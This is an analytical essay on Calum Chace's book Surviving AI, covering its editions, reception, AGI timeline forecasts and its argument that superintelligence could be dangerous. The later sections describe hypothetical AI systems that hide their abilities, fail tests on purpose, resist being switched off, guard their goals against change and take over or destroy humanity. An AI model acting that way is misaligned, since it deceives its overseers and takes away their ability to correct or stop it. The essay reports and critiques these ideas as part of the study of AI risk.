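# Calum Chace's Surviving AI (2015): its forecasts of superintelligence and its case for the risk

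## The book, its author and its main terms

*Surviving AI: The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* is a book for general readers by the British writer Calum Chace. He published the first edition in the summer of 2015 and has revised it since. It is about what artificial intelligence (AI) may do to people over the coming decades. Chace spends some time on the loss of jobs to machines, but most of the book concerns the possibility that engineers will one day build a machine as capable as a human being, that far more capable machines will follow soon after, and that people may not survive them. He thinks the arrival of such machines could also go extremely well. According to the blurb, which Chace reposted in *Surviving AI is now available at Amazon*, AI will make humans "almost godlike" if we get it right, and if we get it wrong, "extinction is not the worst possible outcome".

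The book is a primer, and few of its ideas are Chace's own. He acknowledges large debts to Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who expects human-level AI soon and mostly welcomes it, and to Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who argued that it could be a disaster.

### How Chace came to write it

Chace came to AI from outside the field. He studied philosophy at Oxford, worked for thirty years in business as a marketer, strategy consultant and chief executive, and retired in 2012 to write, according to the biography that accompanies Danaylov's interview *Calum Chace on Surviving AI* (2016). (Chace himself has also given the year as 2011.)

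Chace told the story of *Surviving AI* in *From Peak Horse to Peak Human*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast recorded in 2024 or later. He wrote his first article on AI in 1980, expecting machines to take over work within a few years, and he now says he was wrong about pretty much everything. He read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999 and has followed the subject since. After retiring, he wrote *Pandora's Brain*, a novel about the first conscious machine, which he hoped Ridley Scott would film, but Scott did not. Somebody then told Chace that the novel was really a non-fiction book, so he rewrote it as one.

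The anecdote is polished, and Chace has given about 200 talks, but it is consistent with the 2016 interview, in which he and Danaylov were already discussing *Surviving AI* as a companion to the novel. The failed forecast of 1980 also influenced him. He is fond of Amara's Law, the observation that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run.

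*Surviving AI* came out at a good time for a primer. Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014. It is a long and difficult book, and scholars paid attention to it. Brundage (2015) reviewed it for the journal *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessmen Elon Musk and Bill Gates were also warning about AI in public. Chace credits Bostrom for this. In late 2015 he told Sophie Roell, in the interview *The best books on Artificial Intelligence*, that Bostrom's argument was so thorough and his credentials so solid that people like these suddenly took notice. In a later blog post Chace complained that the media had picked up only the three men's warnings, though they had also talked about AI's promise.

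### Editions

Sources disagree about when Chace's *Surviving AI* (2015) was published. The trade record and Goodreads both give 29 July 2015, another listing gives 31 August, and Chace's author profile gives September. The September date probably comes from the official launch, which Chace held on 15 September in a London conference room lent by Google, as he reported in *Book launch event for Surviving AI*. The July date is the best supported. In mid-July he was still promising the book for "later this summer".

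A second edition followed in 2018, according to How to Learn Machine Learning's *Review of Surviving AI by Calum Chace*. Chace also combined and updated material from *Surviving AI* and *The Economic Singularity*, his book about automation and jobs, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Two Singularities*. He then spent much of 2020 on third editions of the two original books. They now share their first two parts, "AI Today" and "AI Tomorrow", and Chace says that most of the changes to *Surviving AI* are in these parts. By that account, the later chapters, on superintelligence, changed less.

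The book's text has certainly grown. Chace wrote on his blog in 2015 that the first audiobook, read by the voice artist Joe Hempel, ran to four and a half hours. The version now on sale at Audible, read by Chace, lasts six hours and 49 minutes. A slower reader may account for some of the difference, but hardly all of it.

Anyone quoting the book has to be careful about which edition they use. Online shops still attach the date July 2015 to copies of about 300 pages, but a reader who reviewed the first edition in January 2016 counted 208. The wording has also changed. In the 2015 introduction, as a reader quotes it, the arrival of superintelligence "would represent" a technological singularity. On an undated page where Chace offers translation rights to *Surviving AI*, the same sentence has "will represent", which is slightly more confident, though both versions keep the proviso "if and when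 it happens".

### What the book contains

The first edition had nine chapters in four parts: narrow AI, general AI, superintelligence and "friendly" AI, which is the project of making sure that very capable machines are safe. *New book*, which Chace wrote before publication, describes the order of the contents. He begins with a brief history of the science and its present state, then turns to the benefits and risks of the short and medium term. A short story shows everyday life with better AI. One reader in 2019 remembered a woman called Julia, whose digital assistant wakes her at the right point in her sleep cycle and coaches her body language in meetings. Chace then discusses unemployment and killer robots, and after those, machines with human-level minds and what to do about them.

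Despite that order, Chace says he gives most of the book to superintelligence because the risk of extinction is so enormous.

### The main terms

Chace defines intelligence as "an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition does not include kindness or wisdom. This omission is deliberate in this kind of argument, since it allows for a machine that is extremely intelligent and has terrible goals. One Goodreads reader objected that real intelligence must include some altruism.

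All AI in 2015 was *narrow*, meaning that it was good at particular tasks and useless outside them. Chace gives the example of a machine that learns snakes and ladders and then has to forget it to learn Ludo. An *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is an AI system that can carry out any cognitive task a human can. Chace told Roell that an AGI also has volition, a will of its own, and that it may or may not be conscious. Volition is an extra requirement, because a machine could carry out all those tasks without wanting anything.

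A *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than any human across all areas of thought. The route usually proposed is an *intelligence explosion*, in which a machine reaches human level, keeps improving itself, and quickly becomes thousands or millions of times smarter than the cleverest person.

In mathematics and physics, a *singularity* is a point at which a variable becomes infinite, as gravity does at the centre of a black hole, and the known laws no longer hold. Chace uses the word for two events. The *technological singularity* is the arrival of superintelligence, after which the normal rules no longer apply and nobody can see beforehand what will happen. The *economic singularity*, which he expects first, is the point at which machines can do every paid job better and more cheaply than people. In the first edition he wrote only of a time when AI could do "a majority of jobs" better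 than humans, but by the time of the Future of Life Institute podcast he had extended this to everything that people do for money.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. In the second case, people might survive but live badly. Chace worries, for instance, about an elite that owns all the machines and suppresses everyone else. Such a regime would count as permanent ruin if it could never be overthrown.

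### Can people build an AGI?

Chace asks three questions about AGI: whether we can build one, if so when, and whether it will be safe. A January 2016 review quotes all three, so they date from the first edition. He thinks the first is the closest to being answered. His answer is "probably, as long as we don't go extinct first", which the writer and entrepreneur Derek Sivers copied into his March 2019 notes on *Surviving AI*, apparently from a later edition. Chace is a little more guarded in the 2015 text, where he concedes that nobody knows for certain whether people can build a brain or a conscious machine, but concludes that in principle they should be able to.

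Chace argues that engineers should be able to build a machine that thinks, mainly because evolution has already produced a material thing that thinks, the human brain. Evolution did this slowly, wastefully and without a goal, as a by-product of billions of creatures struggling to survive. Scientists have goals and work much faster.

The first half of this argument is strong. If brains are purely physical, then some arrangements of matter think, and it would be odd if only arrangements of cells could. The second half is weaker, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years and an immense number of animals to produce thinking brains, and working faster doesn't guarantee that researchers will achieve the same result in a few decades or even centuries.

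We also can't infer much about how often intelligence evolves from the fact that humans evolved it, because only a species that had evolved intelligence could ask the question. Chace's partial answer is that octopuses seem to be conscious even though they share no recent common ancestor with humans, which suggests to him that consciousness is more than a coincidence. But no octopus has human-level general intelligence, and by Chace's own definition an AGI doesn't have to be conscious.

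Chace uses the comparison with flight to answer another worry, that nobody understands the brain well enough to build one. People long tried to fly by copying birds and failed, then succeeded by a different method. Chace notes that nobody fully understands how birds fly even now, yet aircraft go further and faster than birds do. Engineers might likewise build general intelligence without ever working out how neurons produce it.

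The comparison with the Wright brothers answers the objection that "you can't build what you don't understand", but it doesn't show that intelligence is like flight. The Wright brothers could tell at once whether their machine was in the air. It is harder to tell whether a machine can do "any cognitive task a human can do", because the list of tasks is long and vague, and a machine may do well on much of it and fail on the rest.

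If nothing else works, researchers could try copying a brain. They would have to scan it in enough detail, model how its parts behave, and run the result on a powerful enough computer. Chace told Roell that the process would involve slicing a brain very thinly, mapping the neurons and their connections, and rebuilding the whole inside a computer. He admitted that this had come to look several orders of magnitude harder, because each of the brain's roughly 85 billion neurons turns out to be something like a small computer. He had seen one estimate that the brain performs 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, but he still thought computers would eventually be able to handle that.

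Chace also discusses three arguments that an artificial mind is impossible. The first is the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook, so he appears to understand the language but doesn't. The second is that consciousness depends on quantum effects that no machine can replicate. The third is that humans have souls. Chace, an atheist, cheerfully told Roell that we may end up with an AI that can do everything a human can but has no soul, and he wondered whether the AI would care very much.

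The same reply answers much of the other two objections. Searle's man gives the right answers regardless of what he understands, and a machine without consciousness might still outthink people. Both are objections to the idea that a machine could have an inner life, so they have much less force against AGI, which Chace defines by what it can do.

### Reception

Much of the praise in circulation predates the book's publication. On 16 July 2015 Chace published a long list of endorsements from advance readers, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Two of the endorsers, David Wood of the London Futurists and Kenneth Cukier of *The Economist*, later hosted the launch, according to the programme on Meetup. The endorsements are evidence that people in the field thought the book respectable, but of little else. The least enthusiastic came from Stuart Armstrong,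 a colleague of Bostrom's, who called it "a good overview of a lot of the issues".

The most useful comment on the book is by John Danaher, of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, because he explains where the book fits as well as praising it. Danaher thought Chace had bridged a gap between the "complex and sometimes esoteric" writings of theorists such as Bostrom and the pronouncements of Musk, Gates and Hawking in the popular press.

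Independent reviewers mostly see the book as an introduction for newcomers, but are less enthusiastic about the result. Callan, in *Surviving AI, by Calum Chase* (the blogger misspells the name throughout), found it sober, balanced and far clearer than Bostrom, but learned little from it beyond how uncertain nearly everything about the subject is. Callan would send beginners to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* instead, because it has more passion. The blog post *If you're not thinking about AI, you're not thinking* (2016) recommends the book as an excellent starting point for newcomers. Sivers gave it six out of ten and also recommends that people who know nothing about AI start there.

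About 600 people have rated the book on Goodreads, two thirds of them giving it four or five stars. Written reviews often mention its brevity, as a virtue or a fault. Readers also complain that it lacks technical depth, an index and a bibliography. One reviewer, in November 2015, asked why Chace considers only AI that people build on purpose, when it might emerge by accident from connected systems. The harshest, in May 2018, criticized a passage near the end about waiting for a clear warning sign and then banning further research, saying it used "could", "perhaps" and "with luck" so often that it was almost meaningless. Someone who read the 2015 edition in January 2026 was more forgiving, calling it "a bit dated, but not too much".

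## How the book arrives at its dates

"When?" is the second of Chace's three questions about AGI, and he answers it with a wide range of dates. According to a review on How to Learn Machine Learning, written after the second edition, he presents the opinions of the machine learning researchers Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton and debates when the singularity will come. Some experts didn't think the question was urgent. Sivers's notes on the book, posted at sive.rs, include a remark, usually credited to Ng, comparing worry about evil AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

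Chace gave his own dates while promoting the first edition. In *Two Singularities*, a post of 3 September on Danaylov's blog, he wrote that superintelligence was probably decades away rather than years, but "quite likely this century" (Chace, 2015). He expected machines to take most people's jobs sooner, within three decades. In November he told Roell that AGI was possible in the next few decades, by which he meant "somewhere between 4 and 8 decades", or 2055 to 2095 counting from 2015.

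This range comes from an interview, so it is evidence of what Chace thought in November 2015, not of what any edition of *Surviving AI* forecasts. He said only that AGI was possible in that period and gave no probability. He also didn't explain how he chose the range, though the rest of the interview shows much of what he could have based it on.

### Thirty strides to the Moon

Chace believes that computing improves exponentially, by a constant factor in each period. He cites Moore's Law, which he states as a doubling every 18 months in the processing power that $1,000 will buy. Since people find this kind of growth hard to imagine, he asked Roell to picture someone taking 30 strides, starting with one metre and doubling the length each time. Thirty ordinary strides cover about 30 metres, but Chace said the doubling strides would take the walker to the Moon on the 29th and back on the 30th.

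The arithmetic is right. The first *n* strides cover 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 metres in total, so after 28 of them the walker has gone about 268,000 kilometres, short of the Moon at about 384,000 kilometres. The 29th stride takes the total to 537,000 kilometres, well past the Moon. The 30th is one metre longer than all the earlier strides together, so a walker who turned round before taking it would land one metre past the starting point.

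The book's second example, which Sivers copied out, is the growth of a human body. A body contains around 27 trillion cells, and the book says it takes 46 rounds of cell division to make them, though 45 would be enough. The example is awkward for Chace because people stop growing, as do most things that grow exponentially for a while. Critics of Kurzweil often make this point about computers, arguing that engineers can't go on packing transistors closer together because the chips will eventually overheat.

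Chace answered Roell with Kurzweil's argument that integrated circuits are only the fifth technology in a longer run of exponential improvement, which also includes vacuum tubes. When one technology reached its limits, another took over, and optical, three-dimensional or quantum computing could be next. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the limits of silicon must end the growth, but it is less convincing as a prediction, because four successful transitions don't guarantee that the fifth will happen on time. Chace said that nobody, including him, knew how long the growth would continue.

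The stride analogy has a more basic problem. We can work out how many strides the walker needs because we know how far away the Moon is, but nobody in 2015 knew how much computing power an AGI would need, or whether computing power was the main thing missing. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it doubles about 27 times in four decades and 53 times in eight. Computers would then be roughly 100 million times as powerful as in 2015 at the start of Chace's range and 10 million billion times as powerful at the end, so any hardware requirement he had in mind was extremely vague.

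There was also some evidence that faster computers had not brought human-level AI much closer. The economist Robin Hanson had informally asked about ten AI experts how far their subfields had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), around half of the answers were between 5% and 10%, and only one of the six experts who commented on acceleration had noticed any. By Chace's version of Moore's Law, computers had become about 10,000 times more powerful in those 20 years. At 10% every two decades, covering the whole distance would take 200 years.

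Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, pointed out that the answers Hanson collected fit badly with the 30 or 40 years that experts usually give when asked for a date. One explanation she considered is that his small sample happened to include slow subfields or researchers who are hard to impress. Ten people are too few to refute Chace, but their answers show that he needs a further argument to get from exponential growth in hardware to exponential progress in AI.

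### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil had supplied such an argument and a definite date. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers describes Kurzweil's method in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I* (2015). Kurzweil estimates how much computation a brain does and projects the growth of computing power until machines match it, in about 2020. He then allows roughly another decade for the software, since programmers can develop it only when they have fast enough machines. Dettmers finds some support for this last step in deep learning, where good ideas from the 1990s were impractical until researchers could run them on graphics chips.

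Chace told Roell that Kurzweil had for years been predicting AGI in 2029, followed by an intelligence explosion and the uploading of human minds by 2045. Chace has never been sure what Kurzweil thinks will happen in the 16 years between. If an AGI can rapidly make itself smarter, 16 years is a long time to wait for the explosion.

Chace thinks Kurzweil is too optimistic, both about how soon AGI will come and about what it will do to us. He defends Kurzweil against people who call him a snake-oil salesman, and says that Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, deals rigorously with objections. But Chace also finds him "devoid of doubt". This criticism of Kurzweil's confidence doesn't explain why AGI should take at least 26 years longer than Kurzweil expects.

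Kurzweil's record doesn't settle the matter either. USC's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) credits him with a correct forecast about military drones and with predicting in 1990 that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, which happened in 1997. In 2010 Kurzweil rated his own accuracy at 86%, but some independent estimates are much lower. Chess also suited his method unusually well, because the computer that won relied heavily on speed. His date for AGI, 2029, was still the earliest of 18 people's guesses in an informal survey published by Packt in 2018, several years after Chace's interview. The latest guess, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, was 2200.

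### The brain and its 10<sup>21</sup> operations

Chace's better reason for choosing later dates than Kurzweil's was that the brain had turned out to be more complicated than people had thought. He didn't name a source for the estimate of 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second that he mentioned to Roell, but it probably came from Dettmers's post, published that July, which gave the same figure.

To reach his estimate, as Dettmers explains it, Kurzweil multiplies the number of neurons by the number of connections each one has and by the rate at which neurons fire, about 200 times a second. Using Dettmers's figure of 86 billion neurons and 10,000 connections each, the middle of his range for the cerebrum, this method gives around 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. Dettmers objects that it ignores much of what neurons do. For example, the branches on which a neuron receives its signals produce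 electrical spikes of their own, and in 2013 researchers first collected the data to show that these spikes matter for processing information. He compares one neuron to a small convolutional network, the kind of artificial neural network that engineers use to recognize images. He considers his own estimate a lower bound because it leaves out most of the chemistry inside the cell.

On an exponential curve, a large correction adds little time. Going from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> takes about 13 doublings, or 20 years at Chace's rate. If we correct Kurzweil's calculation in this way and change nothing else, his 2029 becomes 2049, which is close to the beginning of Chace's range. Chace didn't present such a calculation to Roell, and it may not be how he arrived at his dates. But someone could accept most of Kurzweil's reasoning and, with this correction, still end up with dates in the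 second half of the century.

Dettmers thought a singularity unlikely this century, because he believed Kurzweil was wrong about the growth of computing power as well as about the brain. Chace accepted Dettmers's figure for the brain but still expected computers to catch up. They will if computing power keeps growing exponentially for long enough, which Dettmers doubted.

The figure of 10<sup>21</sup> operations may also be much too high for Chace's purpose. The Alignment Forum post *Comments on "The Singularity Is Nowhere Near"* disputes it, and its author added in December 2025 that he was "more confident" than ever in that part of the argument. Chace's own comparison with flight also suggests the figure may be too high, because engineers who don't copy the brain may not need to reproduce everything a neuron does. In that case, the figure applies to only one route to AGI, and other routes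 may need less computation.

### The survey by Müller and Bostrom

The most systematic evidence about dates available to Chace was a survey that Bostrom and another philosopher, Vincent Müller, ran in 2012 and 2013, partly for use in *Superintelligence*. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the full results. Müller and Bostrom avoided words such as "AGI" and "singularity", which might have put some people off, and asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption and give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI would exist.

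Müller and Bostrom put the questions to four groups. The PT-AI group had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and most of them did no technical work. The AGI group had attended two conferences in Oxford in December 2012, and most of them did technical work and wanted the field to return to pursuing general intelligence. EETN is the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. TOP100 was a list of the hundred most cited living authors in AI. The years in the table are medians among the people who gave a year.

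| Group | Asked | Answered | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Some other versions of this table are wrong. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the TOP100 group, but these are the combined figures, probably copied from the wrong row. The mistake makes the most eminent researchers' 50% date appear ten years earlier than it was.

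The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 answers behind the combined 50% date of 2040, and it was the only group with a median that early. The other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050. The mean of all the answers was 2081, because a few people chose dates very far in the future. Müller and Bostrom also left out answers of "never". Only seven people gave that answer for the 50% date, but 28 did for the 90% date, and counting them would have made the 90% median later than 2075.

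Another question was how long it would take to get from HLMI to superintelligence, which Müller and Bostrom described as machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions. The median respondent thought there was a 10% chance of this within two years and a 75% chance within 30. Müller and Bostrom summarize this by saying that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. Again, the AGI group was much more confident than the rest: its median for 30 years was 90%, compared with 60% for PT-AI, 55% for EETN and only 50% for TOP100. None of the groups thought a jump within two years was likely, so the survey gives little support to a very sudden intelligence explosion. (Müller and Bostrom also asked whether the results would be good or bad for humanity.)

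### How far to trust the experts

People who take HLMI seriously may have been more likely to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to fill in "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. About two thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences organized or hosted by Müller or Bostrom. The blog Slate Star Codex later complained that the survey oversampled people at "weird futurist conferences".

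Müller and Bostrom anticipated this objection. They picked 28 people at random from those in the PT-AI and TOP100 groups who hadn't answered, and pressed them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the one from PT-AI expected it later. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that the people who hadn't answered were more sceptical, but they admitted that the sample was too small to be sure, and 25 of the 28 still hadn't answered.

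The sample included many people who knew the field. Of the 170 responses, 107 came from computer scientists and 20 from philosophers. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving says TOP100 was the only survey group it knew of that consisted of AI scientists, wasn't dominated by HLMI enthusiasts and was chosen by an objective standard. I would therefore give more weight to that group's 2050 than to the combined 2040, though the 2050 figure is the median of only 29 people.

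AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect people who work on AGI to be too optimistic: optimists are more likely to choose such work, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. But people who work on AGI have probably thought harder than other AI researchers about when it will arrive.

Perhaps nobody is good at this kind of forecasting. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, and somewhat under a third expected human-level AI by 1992. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, which many prominent AI researchers attended, the organizers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 answers, 41% were "more than 50 years" and another 41% were "never". Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a harder test than doing most jobs, but these answers still differ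 strikingly from those Müller and Bostrom got six years later.

Müller and Bostrom didn't claim to have solved this problem. They knew that AI forecasts tend to fall about 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made, and their own survey's combined median was 27 years ahead. They wrote that they aimed to "gauge the perception" of experts, and that readers should take the results with some grains of salt. The respondents' views on methods are another reason for caution. When asked which approaches would contribute most to HLMI, 48% chose cognitive science and only 40% chose artificial neural networks, which have since been behind nearly all the major advances. Nobody in TOP100 chose brain emulation, although 46% of the AGI group did.

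### What Chace needs the dates for

Chace can't simply have copied his dates from the survey. His range begins 15 years after the survey's combined 50% date, and its midpoint, 2075, is the year by which the median respondent expected HLMI with 90% confidence. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since Chace's AGI has to manage every cognitive task while an HLMI only has to do most jobs. He was probably also more cautious than the people Müller and Bostrom surveyed.

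Chace's main argument doesn't need precise dates. He told Roell that AGI would have such a massive impact that we have to take the possibility seriously. For that, it is enough that AGI this century isn't far-fetched. The survey supports that much quite well. Even if we exclude the AGI group and add several decades to everyone else's 50% date, most of the answers remain within the century.

However, Chace also used his dates to reassure people. "We have time", he told Roell, to make sure that AGI is safe before it arrives. The survey undermines this reassurance, because its median respondent saw a one in ten chance of HLMI by 2022, seven years after the book came out. Chace also quoted Hinton's forecast that computers would have common sense within about ten years, and called it startling. Someone who took these forecasts seriously might still have guessed that AGI would come after 2055,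 but would also have prepared for it to come much sooner.

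## How the book argues that superintelligence could be dangerous

Chace's third question about AGI is whether it will be safe, and he thinks it may well not be. He argues that machines could become much faster and cleverer than people, and that the cleverest beings on the planet decide what happens to the rest. Such a machine could destroy us without hating us, simply because it had a goal that conflicted with our survival, and nobody knows how to write a goal that will stay safe for ever.

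Most of this argument is Bostrom's. One Goodreads reviewer noticed that Chace refers to *Superintelligence* more often in the second half of the book. According to Brundage's summary, Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that building a superintelligence is likely to end in catastrophe by default, so its designers need to take great care. Chace accepts the danger but has doubts about the remedy.

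### Speed

According to Sivers's notes at sive.rs, Chace says that signals travel at about 100 metres per second in the brain and 200 million metres per second in a computer. He therefore says that an AGI made by copying a brain could run two million times faster than a human. At that speed, it would get through a year's thinking in 16 seconds.

The division is right, but it compares only the speeds of signals. A thought takes many steps, and the time each step takes also depends on how far the signals travel and how long the parts take to process them. A signal crosses 10 centimetres of brain in a thousandth of a second. In a computer that fills a hall 200 metres long, a signal gets from one end to the other in a millionth of a second, so the computer is still ahead, but only by a factor of a thousand.

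Processing may limit the speed of thought more than distance does. Chace notes that the chemical jump from one neuron to the next is much slower than the electrical signal along the neuron. A computer that copied a brain would have to calculate the effects of this chemistry, and its speed would depend on how many operations it could do per second. By the figure Chace quoted to Roell, a machine that did 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second would run the copy at human speed, however fast its wiring. To think two million times faster, it would need two million times the capacity, which would take another 31 years at Chace's rate of doubling.

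A machine that thought only a thousand times faster than its makers would still be alarming, but Chace also expects it to keep redesigning itself. He sees no compelling reason why it should stop at ten, a hundred or a million times human intelligence, according to a sentence a Goodreads reviewer copied from the first edition. This is a reasonable warning against assuming a convenient limit, but there is no unit for measuring a million times human intelligence.

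### Who would be in charge

Chace's favourite comparison is with chimpanzees. In *The Four Cs*, a blog post written after OpenAI launched its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, he points out that there are fewer than half a million chimpanzees and eight billion humans, and that the chimpanzees' survival depends entirely on what humans decide. Sivers's notes compare humanity against a superintelligence with internet access to the Amish against the US Army.

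We might not get any warning. In the first edition, Chace wrote that a superintelligent machine would stay hidden until it had ensured its own survival. The Turing test measures whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Chace thinks a machine clever enough to pass it would be clever enough to fail on purpose.

That line assumes that the machine already wants to survive. Bostrom argues that it might, because a machine can rarely achieve its goal after somebody has switched it off, so almost any goal gives it a motive to prevent that. Chace and Wood (2023) discussed such unplanned sub-goals and the case of a badly configured coffee fetcher in *The 4 Cs of Superintelligence*, an episode of their London Futurists podcast. A strong enough desire to fetch the coffee could make the machine resist being switched off, even if nobody had programmed it to fear death.

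### Paperclips

The best-known example of a seemingly harmless goal that leads a machine to kill everyone is Bostrom's, which Chace retold to Roell in November 2015. A paperclip manufacturer builds the first AGI and gives it the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The machine notices that humans consist of atoms it could use for paperclips, and turns them into paperclips. It then develops a space programme to convert the rest of the universe as well.

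Chace called this paperclip scenario absurd, and Bostrom himself calls it a cartoon. Asking for fewer paperclips might not remove the danger. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on how goals go wrong, explains that a machine whose goal is to have only ten paperclips can always become a little more certain that it has ten, so it could go on using up resources to check.

Chace supports the example with a more general argument. People can live only in a narrow range of conditions. We need the right mixture of oxygen and nitrogen in the air, for instance, and the materials we use for food. A superintelligence could have any goal, and many goals would involve changing or removing something we depend on.

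This shows that a goal picked at random would probably be bad for us. But the builders of a superintelligence wouldn't pick its goal at random, so Chace also has to show that they would probably get it wrong.

### Goals that have to last for ever

Human wellbeing would be a muddled goal for the builders to give a machine. Chace told Roell that people disagree about what wellbeing is, and that each person has goals that contradict one another. A machine with that goal might freeze, change the goal or do something perverse.

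The goal "make all humans happy" is clearer, but no better. In Chace's example, the superintelligence puts each of us in a little coffin and a straitjacket, feeds us through a tube and stimulates the pleasure centres of our brains for ever. Everybody is happy, but humanity is effectively gone. This example comes from Bostrom too, and Chace's main addition is the coffins. Bostrom calls the problem *perverse instantiation*, meaning that the machine does what its makers asked in a way they would have hated.

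Chace also discusses the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for his stories. The first forbids a robot to harm a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. The second requires it to obey people, and the third to protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with an earlier law. Chace asks how far ahead the robot should look for possible harm, and how it should work out the probability of each outcome. Since the laws set no time limit, he concludes that the robot would be so busy calculating that it would never act.

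This objection isn't very strong, because a programmer could tell the robot to stop calculating after a second and act on its best guess, as people do. Chace's other objection is harder to answer. Both humans and the superintelligence will change over time, and neither would want to be stuck with the morality of the 21st century, just as we would not want a machine whose values had been fixed permanently in 1600.

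In his blog review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Chace says he can't understand why a superintelligence would for ever obey the rules people gave it at the start. He argues that it would live for aeons, think thousands or millions of times faster than we do and discover things we can't guess at. "Surely our instructions will quickly become redundant", he writes, though he adds that Bostrom is a good deal smarter than he is and that he hopes Bostrom is right.

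Bostrom answers that a machine will judge any proposed change to its goals by the goals it already has. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can predict that it would make fewer of them if it dropped that goal, so it has a reason to keep it. This argument is convincing for a machine with one precise goal, but less so for one with the contradictory goals that Chace expects people to supply, because such a machine might have to drop some of them to get anything done.

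### Two reasons not to worry

Some optimists think a superintelligence would be kind because it was intelligent. Sivers copied out the slogan "Intelligence brings enlightenment and enlightenment brings benevolence" and a description of the Whig view of history, in which humanity inevitably progresses towards enlightenment and liberty.

Chace defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. By that definition, a very intelligent machine would be very good at achieving its goals, whatever they are, but that wouldn't make it kind. People may have become kinder as they learned more, but they started out as social animals who needed one another, and a machine wouldn't necessarily start that way.

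The other reason given for not worrying is that it's too early, like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023, Chace and Wood discussed a rival comparison: travelling to Mars without knowing what we'll breathe when we get there. This analogy is better if AGI could become dangerous soon after it arrives, because settlers could deal with overpopulation as it built up, but they would have to work out how to breathe before they left.

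### How likely is disaster?

Chace told Roell that AI would probably turn out either "very, very good for us or very, very bad", and that middling outcomes seemed less likely. He compared this to a strange attractor in chaos theory, a pattern that a system keeps returning to, but the comparison only illustrates his view and is not a reason to believe it.

Chace doesn't put a percentage on disaster. In talks, he used to offer to press a button that had a 50% chance of making everybody in the room godlike, but might also kill them all. He told the Future of Life Institute podcast that he couldn't say how likely it was to kill them, maybe 10% or maybe 50%. Usually only one or two people wanted him to press it.

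Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents how HLMI would affect humanity in the long run. On average, the respondents gave a 31% probability to a bad or extremely bad outcome. The worst option, which included existential catastrophe, averaged 18% overall, but 24% in the AGI group and only 8% in TOP100.

These answers don't fit Chace's two outcomes very well. The respondents gave 24% to "extremely good", which leaves 58% for the middle options (on balance good, more or less neutral and on balance bad). But the question was about machines that can do most human jobs, while Chace was talking about superintelligence, which would be more powerful and so would probably have more extreme effects.

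The division into two outcomes isn't new, since the blog Wait But Why attributes a similar one to Bostrom. A reader who reviewed the first edition on Goodreads in November 2015 rejected it, arguing that people are messy and so are many of the things they make. In the podcast, Chace himself imagined an outcome in the middle, in which a superintelligence goes off to enjoy the universe and leaves people behind on Earth. He thought this would be all right for us but a bit demoralizing.

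### The four Cs

In 2015 Chace believed that people would largely determine whether superintelligence went well or badly. He told Roell that making it safe would be very difficult, but that we were "a smart little mammal" and had quite a lot of time. He had nearly reversed this view by the time the Future of Life Institute released its podcast on 31 July 2025. He now described four possible futures, the "four Cs", and thought the two that people could bring about were impossible.

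People could *cease* developing advanced AI, or they could *control* it forever. Otherwise the machines will decide the outcome, which will be *catastrophe* or *celebration*. In *celebration*, the superintelligence is pleased with us and abolishes death, poverty and war. In the 2023 version, Chace called this last outcome *consent*, meaning that the superintelligence decides we are harmless and of some value.

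Chace thinks it would be sensible to stop developing advanced AI, but that nobody will. He argues that whoever has the better AI wins, so no company, government or army can risk stopping. Even if most governments agreed on a ban, he expects rogue states, criminals and billionaires to carry on. He thinks the rest of the world might be able to enforce a ban for four or five years, while advanced AI still needs enormous server farms that others can find and bomb, but not after computing gets cheaper.

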